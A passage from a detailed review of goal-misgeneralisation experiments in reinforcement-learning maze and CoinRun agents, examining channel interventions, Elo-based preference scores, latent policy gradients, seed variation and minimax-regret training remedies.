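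The difference is good evidence that the channels carry the cheese's location to the rest of the network. But the control swap also had an effect, which it should not have had if the channels carried only that information, so they probably also respond to other features of the maze.

A second comparison gave a weaker result. The team measured the average change in the action probabilities over every free square in 30 mazes.

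| Channels swapped | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese's position made a difference only for the cheese-tracking channels, as expected, but the difference was small. This may be partly because the average includes many squares where the mouse has no real choice.

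The team could also steer the mouse by setting a single value in channel 55 to +5.5. This often sent the mouse to the matching part of the maze, especially if that part was close to the route to the top right. Moving the real cheese worked better, so the 11 channels cannot be the only part of the network that tracks the cheese.

The independent study found that channel 121, near the end of the network, pushes the mouse upwards. When this channel was highly active and the cheese was in the training region, the way to the cheese was almost always up. With the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went up about 95 per cent of the time and usually missed it. Setting the channel to zero raised the success rate from 40 to 52 per cent in mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner. This suggests that the failure comes partly from a signal that was reliable in training but became misleading when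 the cheese moved.

These findings would not apply to the same channel numbers in a retrained network, because nothing in training would make channel 55 take on the same role again. Another network could still contain some channels that track the cheese. Mini and colleagues recorded how the n = 5 network's internal values changed when they removed the cheese from a maze, and subtracting that difference made the mouse mostly ignore the cheese. Turner reports that this works in broadly the same way in networks trained with other region sizes, which is informal evidence for this kind of similarity between networks.

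### One training run per setting

Each of the 15 saved networks comes from a single training run with a different region size, so region size and random seed change together. If the n = 7 network finds more cheese than the n = 6 network, the cause could be the larger region or a luckier seed. A steady improvement over many sizes is hard to attribute to luck, so the general trend is fairly secure, but the value at any one size is not.

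It is also not known how typical the n = 5 network is. An agent from another training run with the same region might reach the cheese in 70 per cent of the same mazes, or in 40 or 95 per cent. Mini and colleagues chose this network partly because it misgeneralised, so it would be a poor basis for estimating how often such networks arise. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained agents with 100 seeds, but their results do not answer the question because those agents looked for coloured lines and never had a fixed corner to learn.

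In the discussion below the statistical post, Turner says that Ulisse Mini later trained his own corner-maze agents with the same network design and found similar behaviour, but Turner gives no figures.

Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, trained new agents with regions up to size 10, for 75 million steps instead of 200 million. They state that their ordinary agents replicate Langosco and colleagues' results. All their agents earned the maximum reward in training, and the ordinary agents again became less biased towards the corner as the region grew, even with the shorter training.

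Their study does not show how much agents with the same region differ. The researchers describe one ordinary agent and one trained with their proposed remedy, and report a single average reward for each region size. That average covers the last 1.5 million training steps, which smooths out fluctuations within a run but does not measure differences between runs.

To apply their remedy, Nait El Barj and Sautory paused training two-thirds of the way through and had the language model GPT-4 Turbo compare pairs of recorded episodes. They used its preferences to build a new reward for the remaining steps. In the test, the treated agent earned more than the untreated one at seven region sizes and about the same at three others. If the remedy did nothing and each of the seven differences were equally likely to favour either agent, all seven would favour the treated one only once in 128 times, so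 the remedy probably has some effect. But much of the largest gain, at size 4, could come from the seeds of the two agents compared there.

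## Varying the training goal across hundreds of agents

The corner-maze networks differed in the size of their training region, with one training run for each size. Brown and Young also trained one agent per setting, but varied the goal and used hundreds of settings. They wanted to know whether an agent's training history predicts which objects it will pursue in situations that training did not cover.

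### Twelve goals, one or two stages

Brown and Young's program makes a maze by turning each cell of an 8 × 8 grid into a wall with probability 0.2, and it discards layouts with unreachable squares. This produces scattered obstacles rather than corridors, so an agent can usually avoid an object by going around it. The agent and the goal start in random places. The agent earns 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 0.1 for every other step, and an episode lasts at most 200 steps. The agent receives the maze as a 128 × 128 pixel image.

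Each goal is a black, red or blue cross, diamond, plus sign or ring, which gives 12 possible goals. Brown and Young trained one agent on each for 3 million steps. They then trained eight copies of each agent for another 3 million steps, one copy on each of the eight red and black goals. That added 96 two-stage agents, for a total of 108. They left out blue second goals because they expected the results to mirror those for red, since red and blue each occupy one colour channel. For their predictive model, they trained another 190 agents in mazes that also contained a worthless second object, which brought the total to 298.

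Brown and Young added green and two new shapes, a circle and a hollow diamond, which brought the number of test objects to 24. Each agent faced all 276 possible pairs of objects in 100 mazes per pair, or 27,600 episodes per agent. The researchers recorded which object the agent reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps. The chance error for a single pair can reach 10 percentage points in either direction, but each object appears in 23 pairs, so averaging across them reduces the error.

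Most of these tests have no correct answer. If an agent trained on a red cross has to choose between a blue cross and a red ring, the training reward does not favour either. Going to the ring is goal misgeneralisation only if the designer wanted something else, such as crosses of any colour.

### From pairwise choices to scores

Brown and Young summarised each agent's choices with the Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players. Each object gets a score V, and the probability that the agent chooses object A over object B is

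P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)).

Suppose an agent reaches A first in 60 mazes, B first in 30 and neither in 10. Brown and Young split such a result into three contests: A beats B in 60 of 90 cases, A beats "nothing" in 60 of 70, and B beats "nothing" in 30 of 40. If "nothing" has a score of zero, A scores 311 and B scores 191. The 120-point gap corresponds to a 0.67 probability that A beats B, which matches the 60 cases out of 90. A negative score means that, with only that object available, the agent would be more likely to run out of time than to reach it.

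Scores can always fit a single pair, but fitting many pairs with one set of scores puts a strong constraint on the agent's choices. If the agent chooses A over B two-thirds of the time and B over C two-thirds of the time, the formula requires it to choose A over C 80 per cent of the time. No set of scores can describe an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

To test whether real agents satisfy this constraint, Brown and Young divided each agent's 276 pairs into four groups, fitted the scores to three and predicted the choices in the fourth. Excluding near-ties, they predicted the right object in 89.73 per cent of the pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. *Developmental cognitive interpretability*, a research agenda that describes the same experiments, presents the method as compressing 276 probabilities into 24 scores.

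The result is informative because the training reward did not require agents to choose consistently between unfamiliar objects. However, it shows only that each agent is consistent with itself. A second agent with the same training could be just as consistent but rank the objects differently.

The scores also do not separate preference from capability. Agents typically did not pursue most objects, and the average scores were negative. An agent that got stuck when an unfamiliar object appeared would score as low as one that ignored the object but could still navigate. Counting the steps in successful episodes, or testing agents with the training goal beside each unfamiliar object, would help tell these cases apart.

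### What the agents carried over from training

Brown and Young measured how much an agent valued a feature such as redness by averaging its scores over all objects with that feature. Among the 12 one-stage agents, shape usually influenced the choice more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect and black the weakest. The maze walls are also black, so an agent could not have distinguished a black goal from a wall by colour alone.

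There were clear exceptions. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Training on one feature could also raise or lower the value of another, an effect Brown and Young call *feature confusion*.

Goals from the first stage often persisted through the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross came to value crosses but kept strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds. To check that this was general, the researchers compared agents that had encountered a feature only in their first goal with agents whose training was the same except for that feature. The agents that had trained on the feature valued it much more. A designer who wanted only red crosses and replaced the goal in the second stage would therefore have an agent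 that still pursued blue diamonds.

When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and taught it less about the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red more than before, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Presumably, the agent already reached most red crosses by seeking red, so learning the shape would have added little reward. In some runs with a shared feature, the agent's reward did not drop when the goal changed.

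The order of the stages mattered for the same reason. When the goals shared a feature, agents often valued crosses much less if the cross came second. Brown and Young found no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common.

### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young then tried to predict an agent's choices from its training history alone. Their method, *latent policy gradients*, simulates training with a list of ten numbers, **w**, in place of the real network's 4.8 million weights. An object is a list **φ** of ten zeros and ones, with a one for its colour and a one for its shape. Its value is

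v = **φ** · S**w**,

where S is a 10 × 10 table called the *saliency matrix*. If the only alternative is to reach nothing, the simulated agent reaches the object with probability σ(v) = e^v / (1 + e^v). With two objects, the probabilities of the three outcomes are proportional to e^v for each object and 1 for neither.

Simulated training changes **w** in small steps that increase

J = σ(v) + τh(σ(v)),

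where v is the value of the training goal and h is the entropy, a measure of randomness that is largest when the probability is one half. The first term favours reaching the goal. The second favours keeping some randomness, and it stops v from growing without limit. Differentiating J gives

∇J = (1 − τv) σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) Sᵀ**φ**.

The steps therefore always change **w** along the direction Sᵀ**φ**, and they stop when v = 1/τ. If training runs until then, the result is

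**w**_new = **w**_old + [(1/τ − **φ** · S**w**_old) / ‖Sᵀ**φ**‖²] Sᵀ**φ**.

This formula is a projection that makes the smallest change to **w** that gives the goal a value of 1/τ. A second stage uses the same formula, starting from the **w** that the first stage produced. The fitted τ is 0.698, so the target value is 1.43. At that value, the simulated agent reaches its goal 81 per cent of the time.

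The saliency matrix S determines how the change spreads across the features. The product SSᵀ is easier to interpret than S itself. Its diagonal measures how strongly each feature drives generalisation: 8.9 for crosses, 6.1 for rings and plus signs, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamonds and 1.6 for black. The off-diagonal entries describe feature confusion. For example, the entry for cross and ring is −1.5, so learning to value crosses makes rings less attractive.

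The formula reproduces several of the observed effects. The table applies it to Brown and Young's fitted numbers, starting from **w** = 0 for simplicity. An object's value is the sum of its colour and shape values.

| Simulated training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond only | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
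| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

After training on a red diamond, a red cross already has a value of 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. The second stage has to add only 0.83 instead of 1.43, and part of that increase goes to red. Crosses end up with a value of 0.36 rather than 0.97, while diamonds keep nearly all of their value. Reversing the training order gives crosses a value of 0.82.

### How well the model predicts

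The full model has 57 fitted numbers, which all 298 agents share. They are τ, a common starting value for **w**, and 55 entries of S. Brown and Young measured the model's error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the predicted probabilities of the three outcomes match the observed shares. They compared the full model with simpler versions.

| Model | Error when fitted to all agents | Error on two-stage agents when fitted only to one-stage agents |
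|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Ignoring the order of the stages | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Without feature confusion | 0.177 | 0.207 |
| Using only the last stage | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Equal probabilities for all three outcomes | 0.368 | 0.378 |

A model fitted only to one-stage training predicts two-stage agents with roughly half the error of an equal-probability guess. Using only the last stage gives poor predictions, which confirms that earlier goals matter. The order of the stages matters much less overall, since ignoring it hardly changes the error in the full fit. Brown and Young accept that order accounts for a small part of the variation and that their model may not capture it fully.

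The two-stage prediction is not a fully independent test, because each of the 96 two-stage agents without distractors began as a copy of a one-stage agent. If the red-cross agent happened to develop an unusually strong preference for crosses, this could affect both the model's fitted parameters and the behaviour of the eight agents copied from that agent. The model has only 57 shared parameters, so it cannot fit every such chance preference, but predicting newly trained agents would be a more independent test.

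How well the model predicts relative preferences depends on the measure. In 88 per cent of pairs that were not near-ties, it correctly identified the object that the agent reached more often. When Brown and Young left out the episodes in which the agent reached neither object, the figure fell to 79 per cent. One likely reason is that the second calculation includes pairs in which the agent rarely reached anything, so three visits to one object and one to the other count as a 75 per cent preference. By another measure, the model predicts relative preferences slightly better than absolute ones. The rank correlation between its values and the Elo scores rose from 0.789 to 0.805 when the researchers subtracted each agent's average from both.

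### Why shape outweighed colour here

In the original yellow-line experiment, the agent chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time, apparently following colour. Brown and Young report the opposite tendency, a preference for shape, and attribute it to the inductive biases of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. They cite two studies of image classifiers, but neither supports a built-in preference for shape.

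In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Given a new object, the networks had to match it with an object of the same shape or one of the same colour. On one set of pictures, they chose the shape match 45 per cent of the time at the start of training and 63 per cent on average after it. The preference for shape therefore developed during training on photographs whose labels often depend on shape.

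Feinman and Lake (2018), in *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, got a similar result with artificial objects. Their untrained convolutional network matched by shape 38 per cent of the time, by colour 42 per cent and by texture 20 per cent. Training on categories defined by shape or by colour produced a preference for that feature, and the colour preference took fewer examples to produce.

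The maze task resembles neither kind of training, because an agent that always seeks a red cross can use either colour or shape. Classifiers that can use either feature tend to favour colour. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained two kinds of convolutional network on images in which colour and shape predicted the label equally well. Both represented colour much more strongly, and colour was the easiest feature to read out from the networks before training. *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (2017) reports a preference for colour even in an agent that learned equal numbers of colour and shape words. Brown and Young's result therefore needs an explanation specific to their experiment.

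The three maze studies differ in several ways at once.

| | Langosco and colleagues | Ramanauskas and Şimşek | Brown and Young |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze size in cells | 3 × 3 to 25 × 25 | 5 × 5 | 8 × 8 |
| Width of a cell in the agent's image | 2–3 pixels in the largest mazes | Almost 13 pixels | 16 pixels |
| Training goal | Yellow line | Yellow, red or white line | 12 goals in black, red or blue |
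| Network design | IMPALA | IMPALA | A smaller convolutional design from early Atari research |
| Training steps | 200 million | 10 million | 3 million per stage |

Brown and Young's objects were large enough for the agent to detect, unlike many of the original lines. But most agents in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's simplified maze still chose the yellow gem, so better visibility alone does not reverse the preference.

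Maze size alone is an unlikely cause. Agents favoured the yellow gem both in 5 × 5 mazes and in a mixture of sizes up to 25 × 25, and Brown and Young's 8 × 8 mazes fall within this range.

The yellow gem in the original test had an extra colour channel, which gave colour an advantage. This probably explains part of the conflict, but not all of it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also offered their red-line agents a blue line and a red gem, which have one channel each. Agent-1983 was an outlier in slightly preferring the blue line, which implies that most of the others chose the gem.

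The background could explain why equal numbers of channels led to different choices. Against black, a blue line is invisible in the red channel, so an agent that relies on this channel cannot follow the line's shape. Brown and Young's walls are black, so their floor must be another colour. If it is white, red and blue objects both appear dark in the green channel, and an agent that relies on that channel would have to tell them apart by shape. Retraining agents with different floor and wall colours would test this.

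*A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) found that every network it tested relied more on shape as the background texture became less conspicuous. The original mazes had textured backgrounds, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents did not switch to a general preference for shape when the textures were gone.

**The choice of shapes.** Some of the disagreement comes from averaging. On the diagonal of SSᵀ, the four training shapes average 6.2 and the three training colours average 3.6. Without crosses and black, the averages are 5.3 for shapes and 4.7 for colours. Diamonds, at 3.5, are weaker than either red or blue. An experiment that used only red and blue diamonds could have concluded that colour outweighs shape, and the agent trained on a red diamond did favour colour. It is unknown how a line or a gem would rank on this scale, so the original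 result might reflect a weak shape as much as a strong colour.

All three studies used PPO, so the basic algorithm cannot explain the difference, but its settings and the network design could. Both studies in which agents favoured the yellow gem used the IMPALA design, and no agent with that design has trained in Brown and Young's mazes, so the existing data cannot separate the effect of the network from the effects of the colours, backgrounds and shapes. Training both designs on the same goals would separate them. A first step that needs less compute, based on Hermann and Lampinen's method, would be to check whether colour or shape is easier to read out from each network before training.

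The studies' observations of their agents are compatible, but they contradict any claim that reinforcement-learning agents favour colour, or favour shape, regardless of how the objects look.

### One seed per training history

Brown and Young trained each agent with a single seed, which they list as a limitation. They argue that the many permutations of goals provide symmetries that serve a similar role to repeated seeds. For example, red-cross, blue-cross and black-cross agents come from different settings, but all provide evidence about how strongly crosses influence an agent.

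This reply works for averages over many training histories. If seeds add random variation to each agent's scores, the variation largely cancels out in a large average. Testing many goals also helps prevent a different error. Researchers who trained a hundred agents on a red cross could measure the effect of the seed very precisely, but they might wrongly conclude that shape always dominates, because no agent would have trained on a diamond.

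The variation cancels better with more independent runs. The comparison of features in one-stage agents uses only three agents for each shape and four for each colour. The two-stage results involve more agents, but all 96 descend from the same 12 first-stage networks. Suppose luck in the first stage typically shifts a score by 100 points, and two groups of 48 two-stage agents are compared. The typical error in the difference between the groups would be about 20 points if all 96 agents were independent, but about 58 points if each group descended from six first-stage networks.

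The reply does not work for claims about a single training history. The contrast between the red-cross and red-diamond agents rests on one run of each. Crosses may be more conspicuous than diamonds, but a second red-diamond agent might also have followed shape. The result for the agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross also comes from a single run, although the averages over other histories make it more credible.

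Results could plausibly vary this much between seeds. Ritter and colleagues trained 15 networks that differed only in their starting weights. The networks had nearly identical accuracy, but their preference for shape varied, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points on one set of pictures. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's mazes, a new seed could reverse an agent's choice. If half of all red-diamond agents followed colour and half followed shape, a single run could show only one of the two outcomes.

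The missing repetitions also make the model's remaining error hard to interpret. Fitting feature values directly to each agent's behaviour gives an error of 0.125, compared with 0.151 for latent policy gradients. The difference could come from regularities that the model misses, or from randomness in training that no model could predict from the training history. Training two agents with the same history but different seeds would help to distinguish these explanations by showing how much the seed contributes.

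The existing agents offer a rough substitute. If red and blue are interchangeable, a red-ring agent and a blue-ring agent should make the same choices when the two colours are swapped in the test. Any difference beyond the chance error of the tests would come from the seed. The symmetry is plausible because the walls are black, the agent is grey, and the fitted strengths of red and blue are close. But there are only four such pairs among the one-stage agents, and a real difference between the colours would be mistaken for an effect of the seed.

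Repeating some of the runs would have been feasible. The 108 agents in the main analysis took 324 million training steps in total, compared with 200 million for one of Langosco and colleagues' agents. Training ten seeds for each of the 12 one-stage goals would have taken 360 million steps.

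## Rebuilding the environments and changing the training mix

The agents in Brown and Young's mazes differed in the goal that earned them reward. Other teams have kept the reward fixed and changed the training levels, usually by adding *distinguishing levels*, in which pursuing the proxy goal earns clearly less reward than pursuing the intended goal. One example is a CoinRun level with the coin halfway along, where an agent that only runs to the right may miss it.

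If a few distinguishing levels are enough to remove the failure, two teams whose level generators differ slightly could get opposite results from what looks like the same experiment. One team also rebuilt three of the games from scratch, which tests whether the failure depends on the original code.

### Random coins in a few training levels

Langosco and colleagues trained a series of CoinRun agents, varying the share of training levels in which the coin was placed randomly instead of at the right-hand end. Each run used 100,000 levels. Placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of them, or about 2,000, made the agent much less likely to run past the coin in the test. Larger shares reduced this behaviour further.

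The team does not state how many agents it trained at each share. The failure rate falls as the share rises, which is unlikely to be due to chance, but the size of the improvement at 2 per cent could be based on a single agent.

The 2 per cent share is not a threshold either. The team tested no share between 0 and 2 per cent, so a smaller one might have worked as well. Larger shares reduced the failure further, so some of it must have remained at 2 per cent. The later paper *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* states the result more strongly, describing 2 per cent as enough to prevent goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun.

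Shah and colleagues reproduced the CoinRun failure with their own modification of the game. Their agent, trained with the coin always at the end of the level, typically ignored a coin in the middle. When they trained an agent with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of the level, it collected coins wherever they appeared in the test. They do not say in their description of the experiment how many training runs they did.

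To add variety to training, Langosco and colleagues moved the coin a long way in a few levels, while Shah and colleagues moved it a short way in every level. The second approach worked less well in the corner maze, where agents kept heading for the corner until the cheese's training region was quite large. This may be because the picture in CoinRun scrolls with the player, so a coin in the middle of a level looks much like one near the end. The maze picture shows where the mouse and the cheese are in the whole maze, which makes it easier to learn a rule that applies only near the corner.

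### A further CoinRun agent

In the 2023 paper *CoinRun*, on preventing goal misgeneralisation in the game of the same name, the standard agent collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 test levels with randomly placed coins. A fixed rule that switches at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving right and down collected 55.50 per cent of the coins, so the agent's score alone is weak evidence that it learned the intended goal.

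The researchers also watched the agent play. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in view behind it. This behaviour and the small margin over the fixed rule are good evidence that they reproduced the failure in at least one agent. The researchers do not report how many agents they trained. With 50,000 levels, the chance error in the score is about 0.4 percentage points either way.

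The score is quite different from the one Langosco and colleagues report. According to a footnote, one of the original researchers confirmed that the two teams used different baselines. The two failure rates are therefore not directly comparable, even though the game, number of levels and length of training were the same.

The paper's remedy is a proprietary algorithm called ACE. The agent first explored 50 test levels without reward. ACE then produced two candidate reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end, and a person could choose between them by comparing two pictures. After 100,000 further training steps on the coin candidate, the agent collected 71.70 per cent of the coins. An agent that pursued the average of both candidates collected 65.42 per cent.

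These gains are far larger than the chance error from the test levels, but the paper reports no repeated runs, and other teams cannot rerun the algorithm because it is proprietary. Unlike the standard agent, the treated agent had also practised in the test environment, so some of the gain might come from practice rather than from a better goal.

### Three games in new code

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* tests most thoroughly whether the failure still occurs when the code is rewritten. The researchers wrote new versions of the corner maze, the two-object maze and Keys and Chests. All three use a grid of 13 × 13 cells, in which each free cell has a 25 per cent chance of becoming a wall. The original mazes varied in size and had exactly one route between any two cells.

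The agent receives grids of ones and zeros instead of a picture, so objects cannot disappear when an image is shrunk, and there are no colour channels or background textures. The corner is also at the top left instead of the top right. If agents still head for the corner, faults in the original images cannot be the cause.

The table shows the three games. The researchers trained agents on mixtures of the two kinds of level and varied the share of distinguishing levels, α, from 0.00001 to 0.1, including 0 and 1 for comparison. The last column gives the approximate α at which ordinary training stopped producing goal misgeneralisation.

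| Game | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels | Training runs per setting | Approximate threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese in a random place | 8 | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish in separate random places | 3 | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | 5 | 10% |

Ordinary training here means drawing levels from a fixed mixture, which researchers call *domain randomisation*. The failure appeared in all three games when distinguishing levels were absent or rare enough. This is strong evidence that the failure does not depend on the Procgen code.

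The evidence is weaker on whether the failure depends on the learning method. The team used PPO and almost the same network design as Langosco and colleagues, and David Krueger is an author of both papers. A test by a different group using a different algorithm would be more independent.

The new code is also much faster. An ordinary run of 200 million steps in either of the cheese games took about 40 minutes on an A100 graphics processor, compared with about 30 hours on an older V100 for the original games. Training a hundred agents on the same setting would take less than three days on one A100.

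The researchers checked that the agents were still competent. Ordinary agents earned high rewards in ordinary levels at every share, except in Keys and Chests with α = 1, where they had never trained on levels with few keys and many chests. In distinguishing levels, agents that missed the cheese still reached the corner or the dish. This rules out a general loss of capability as the main explanation in the two cheese games.

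The check is less conclusive in Keys and Chests, where the researchers measured how many keys the agent carried on average. A distinguishing level has only three chests, so carrying more than three keys suggests that the agent collects too many. But an agent whose goal was to open chests would also carry many keys if it had trouble finding the chests. The new version improves on the original experiment in one respect, by including agents trained only on distinguishing levels. Their scores show how much reward an agent can realistically earn there, which gives readers a maximum to compare other scores with.

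### Why rare levels may not be enough

The paper also proves that training can permit goal misgeneralisation even when some training levels punish the proxy goal. If the reward in each level lies between 0 and 1, a policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly earns as much as the best possible policy in ordinary levels and at most 1 less in distinguishing levels. When a share α of the training levels is distinguishing, its average reward is therefore at most α below the best possible average.

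For example, suppose the best policy earns 0.9 in every level, while a policy that always goes to the corner earns 0.9 in ordinary levels and nothing in distinguishing ones. If 1 per cent of training levels are distinguishing, the corner-seeking policy averages 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891, which is 0.009 below the best policy. Training has a limited budget and rarely finds the best policy. If it may stop anywhere within 0.01 of the best average, it may stop at the corner-seeking policy, which earns nothing when every level after training is distinguishing.

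In general, let ε be the shortfall that training tolerates. If α ≤ ε, training could return a policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly in the new situation. If a share β of the new levels is distinguishing and the policy loses more than C in each, its average reward across the new levels is more than βC below the best possible. In the example, ε = 0.01, β = 1 and the loss in each level is 0.9.

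Like the proof in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, the theorem shows only that misgeneralisation is possible. The researchers state they did not model inductive bias.

The theorem also does not guarantee safety once α exceeds ε. If a misgeneralising policy loses only 0.1 in each distinguishing level, then even when 5 per cent of levels are distinguishing, its average loss in training is only 0.005. Because nobody knows ε for a real PPO run, the theorem cannot predict the thresholds in the table.

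### Why the thresholds differ

How the objects are represented in the agent's input has a large effect on the results. The 1 per cent threshold for Cheese on a Dish comes from a version in which six identical grids mark the dish and one marks the cheese. The researchers added the extra dish grids to get a clearer case of goal misgeneralisation. With a single dish grid, ordinary agents are much less likely to seek the dish, so the threshold would be lower.

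The threshold also depends on when training stops. The researchers continued training in Cheese on a Dish, with three seeds per setting. At a share of 0.1 per cent, agents trained the ordinary way misgeneralised after 200 million steps but gradually stopped with further training. A team with a small computing budget would therefore report that 0.1 per cent is too little, even though a team that could train for longer might find it enough. At lower shares, even 1,500 million steps of ordinary training did not reach the level that most of the paper's alternative methods reached in 200 million.

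The number of distinguishing levels does not explain why CoinRun needed a smaller share of them than the corner maze. The rebuilt games draw new levels throughout training. If each of the 256 parallel copies of the game receives a new level every 128 steps, a run of 200 million steps covers about 1.56 million levels. Corner-maze agents still misgeneralised when 1 per cent of these, or about 15,600 levels, were distinguishing, while CoinRun agents improved greatly with about 2,000 distinguishing levels.

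The time agents spend in those levels could be part of the explanation. A CoinRun episode ends when the agent gets the coin or dies, or after 1,000 steps. Suppose an ordinary level takes 100 steps, and an agent that runs past a random coin stays at the end wall until time runs out. If 2 per cent of 1,000 episodes have random coins and the agent misses four in ten of them, 8 episodes last 1,000 steps and the others last 100. Those 8 episodes make up about 7 per cent of all training steps. In the rebuilt games, by contrast, each level appears to get the same number of steps, so 1 per cent of levels makes up 1 per cent of training steps.

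A CoinRun agent running right passes close to most coins, so a small accidental detour will sometimes earn it the reward, whereas cheese in a maze can lie in the opposite direction from the corner. Training in the rebuilt corner maze also used a learning rate ten times lower than in the original games and a smaller bonus for random behaviour (0.001 instead of 0.01). The smaller bonus may have made accidental detours to the reward rarer.

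Finally, the studies measured different outcomes. Langosco and colleagues counted how often the agent reached the end of a level without the coin. The smallest positive share they tried was 2 per cent. The thresholds for the rebuilt games mark roughly where the average reward in distinguishing levels stops being low.

In an additional experiment, the researchers varied the position of the cheese only in distinguishing levels, placing it within a limited region around the corner, and left it in the corner in the rest. Ordinary training gave low rewards whatever the size of the region. In the original region-size experiment, agents improved as the region grew, but the cheese's position varied in every training level. Widening the region therefore helps little when the cheese is almost always in the corner.

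The threshold therefore depends on the game, encoding, training length and measure of success. Someone who applied the 2 per cent from CoinRun as a general rule would probably add too few distinguishing levels to the corner maze and more than necessary to the dish maze with a single dish grid.

### What the average over seeds can hide

The main results for the rebuilt games are averages over three, five or eight training runs, with a shaded band of one standard error on either side. The standard error is the standard deviation across runs divided by the square root of the number of runs, so the band shows the uncertainty in the average, not the spread of individual runs' results.

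This matters most near a threshold, where some runs might learn the intended goal and others the proxy goal. Suppose four of eight agents earn 0.1 in distinguishing levels and the other four earn 0.7. The average is 0.4 and the standard error is 0.11. If the eight agents were instead spread evenly between 0 and 0.8, the average would still be 0.4 and the standard error would be 0.10. Plots of the average and standard error would look almost identical in the two cases, even though every agent in the first case is 0.3 away from the average.

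If every agent improves gradually as the share of distinguishing levels rises, a designer who adds a few more can expect a slightly better agent. If agents instead split into two groups, adding a few more levels raises the chance of getting a good agent, but any single run could still produce one that ignores the cheese. The smooth curves in the paper are compatible with either pattern. The paper shows no results for individual seeds apart from the maps of success by cheese position.

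A narrow band is more informative, because it rules out an even split among the runs that the researchers trained, but it is weaker evidence about rare failures. If one run in five misgeneralised, a set of three new runs would include no such run about half the time, and a set of eight about 17 per cent of the time. The results for Cheese on a Dish, with three runs per setting, therefore do not rule out a substantial minority of agents that behave differently.

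### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

The paper mainly aimed to test a remedy. It uses *regret*, which is the highest reward any policy could earn in a level minus the reward the agent earns there. The corner-seeking policy in the earlier example has a regret of 0 in ordinary levels and 0.9 in distinguishing ones. Its average regret over the training mixture is tiny, but its largest regret is 0.9 however rare the distinguishing levels are.

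The remedy is to train the policy to minimise the largest regret that an adversary could cause by choosing the levels. The researchers prove that a policy within ε of the optimum for this objective is also within ε of the best average reward for any mixture of the available levels. For small ε, this rules out serious goal misgeneralisation. The guarantee assumes that training gets within ε of the optimum, that the adversary can find the levels with the highest regret, and that the reward is correct in those levels.

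In practice, the adversary is a program that stores 4,096 levels with high estimated regret and repeatedly trains the agent on them. The experiments used two versions. The first, PLR, can only store levels drawn from the training mixture. The second, ACCEL, also makes small changes to stored levels, such as moving a wall or the mouse's starting point. In the main experiments, these changes could make more distinguishing levels from those already in the store, but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

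They combined each version with two ways of estimating the best possible reward. One used the highest reward the agent had ever earned in that level. The other calculated the exact maximum with a program that solves the level. In Keys and Chests, this program compared 21,600 possible orders for collecting the objects, so it would be hard to extend to larger games.

All four combinations prevented goal misgeneralisation in the corner maze when 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing, whereas ordinary training failed. ACCEL with the exact calculation was robust in all three games at every positive share, even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing. The other combinations failed once distinguishing levels became too rare. In a separate experiment, the researchers let ACCEL make changes that could create distinguishing levels, and it prevented the failure even when the training mixture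 contained none.

The clearest failure was in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL did worse than ordinary training when it estimated the best possible reward from the agent's own record. If a level has three chests within reach, but the agent usually opens one and has never opened more, the estimated regret is 0, although the true regret is about 2. The program then discards the level, even though it is the kind the agent needs. The researchers suggest that ACCEL's ability to produce new levels made the problem worse, because ACCEL followed the biased estimates further than PLR did.

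Choosing levels in which the agent earns little reward does not work either. When the researchers tried this in the corner maze, about 80 per cent of the stored levels had no route to the cheese, compared with about 18 per cent of ordinary generated levels. The agents learned so little that they failed even in ordinary levels. Selecting levels by regret avoids this problem because an unsolvable level has zero regret.

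Agents trained with these methods also used more experience in total, because estimating regret requires extra episodes. The number of steps that updated the network was the same, but a run took about twice as long. The longer ordinary runs in Cheese on a Dish make it unlikely that the extra experience explains the whole advantage.

As training proceeds, the program changes the share of distinguishing levels that the agent trains on, so α no longer equals that share. To be useful to anyone repeating these experiments, a report has to include both numbers, as this paper does.

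### An agent that got stuck

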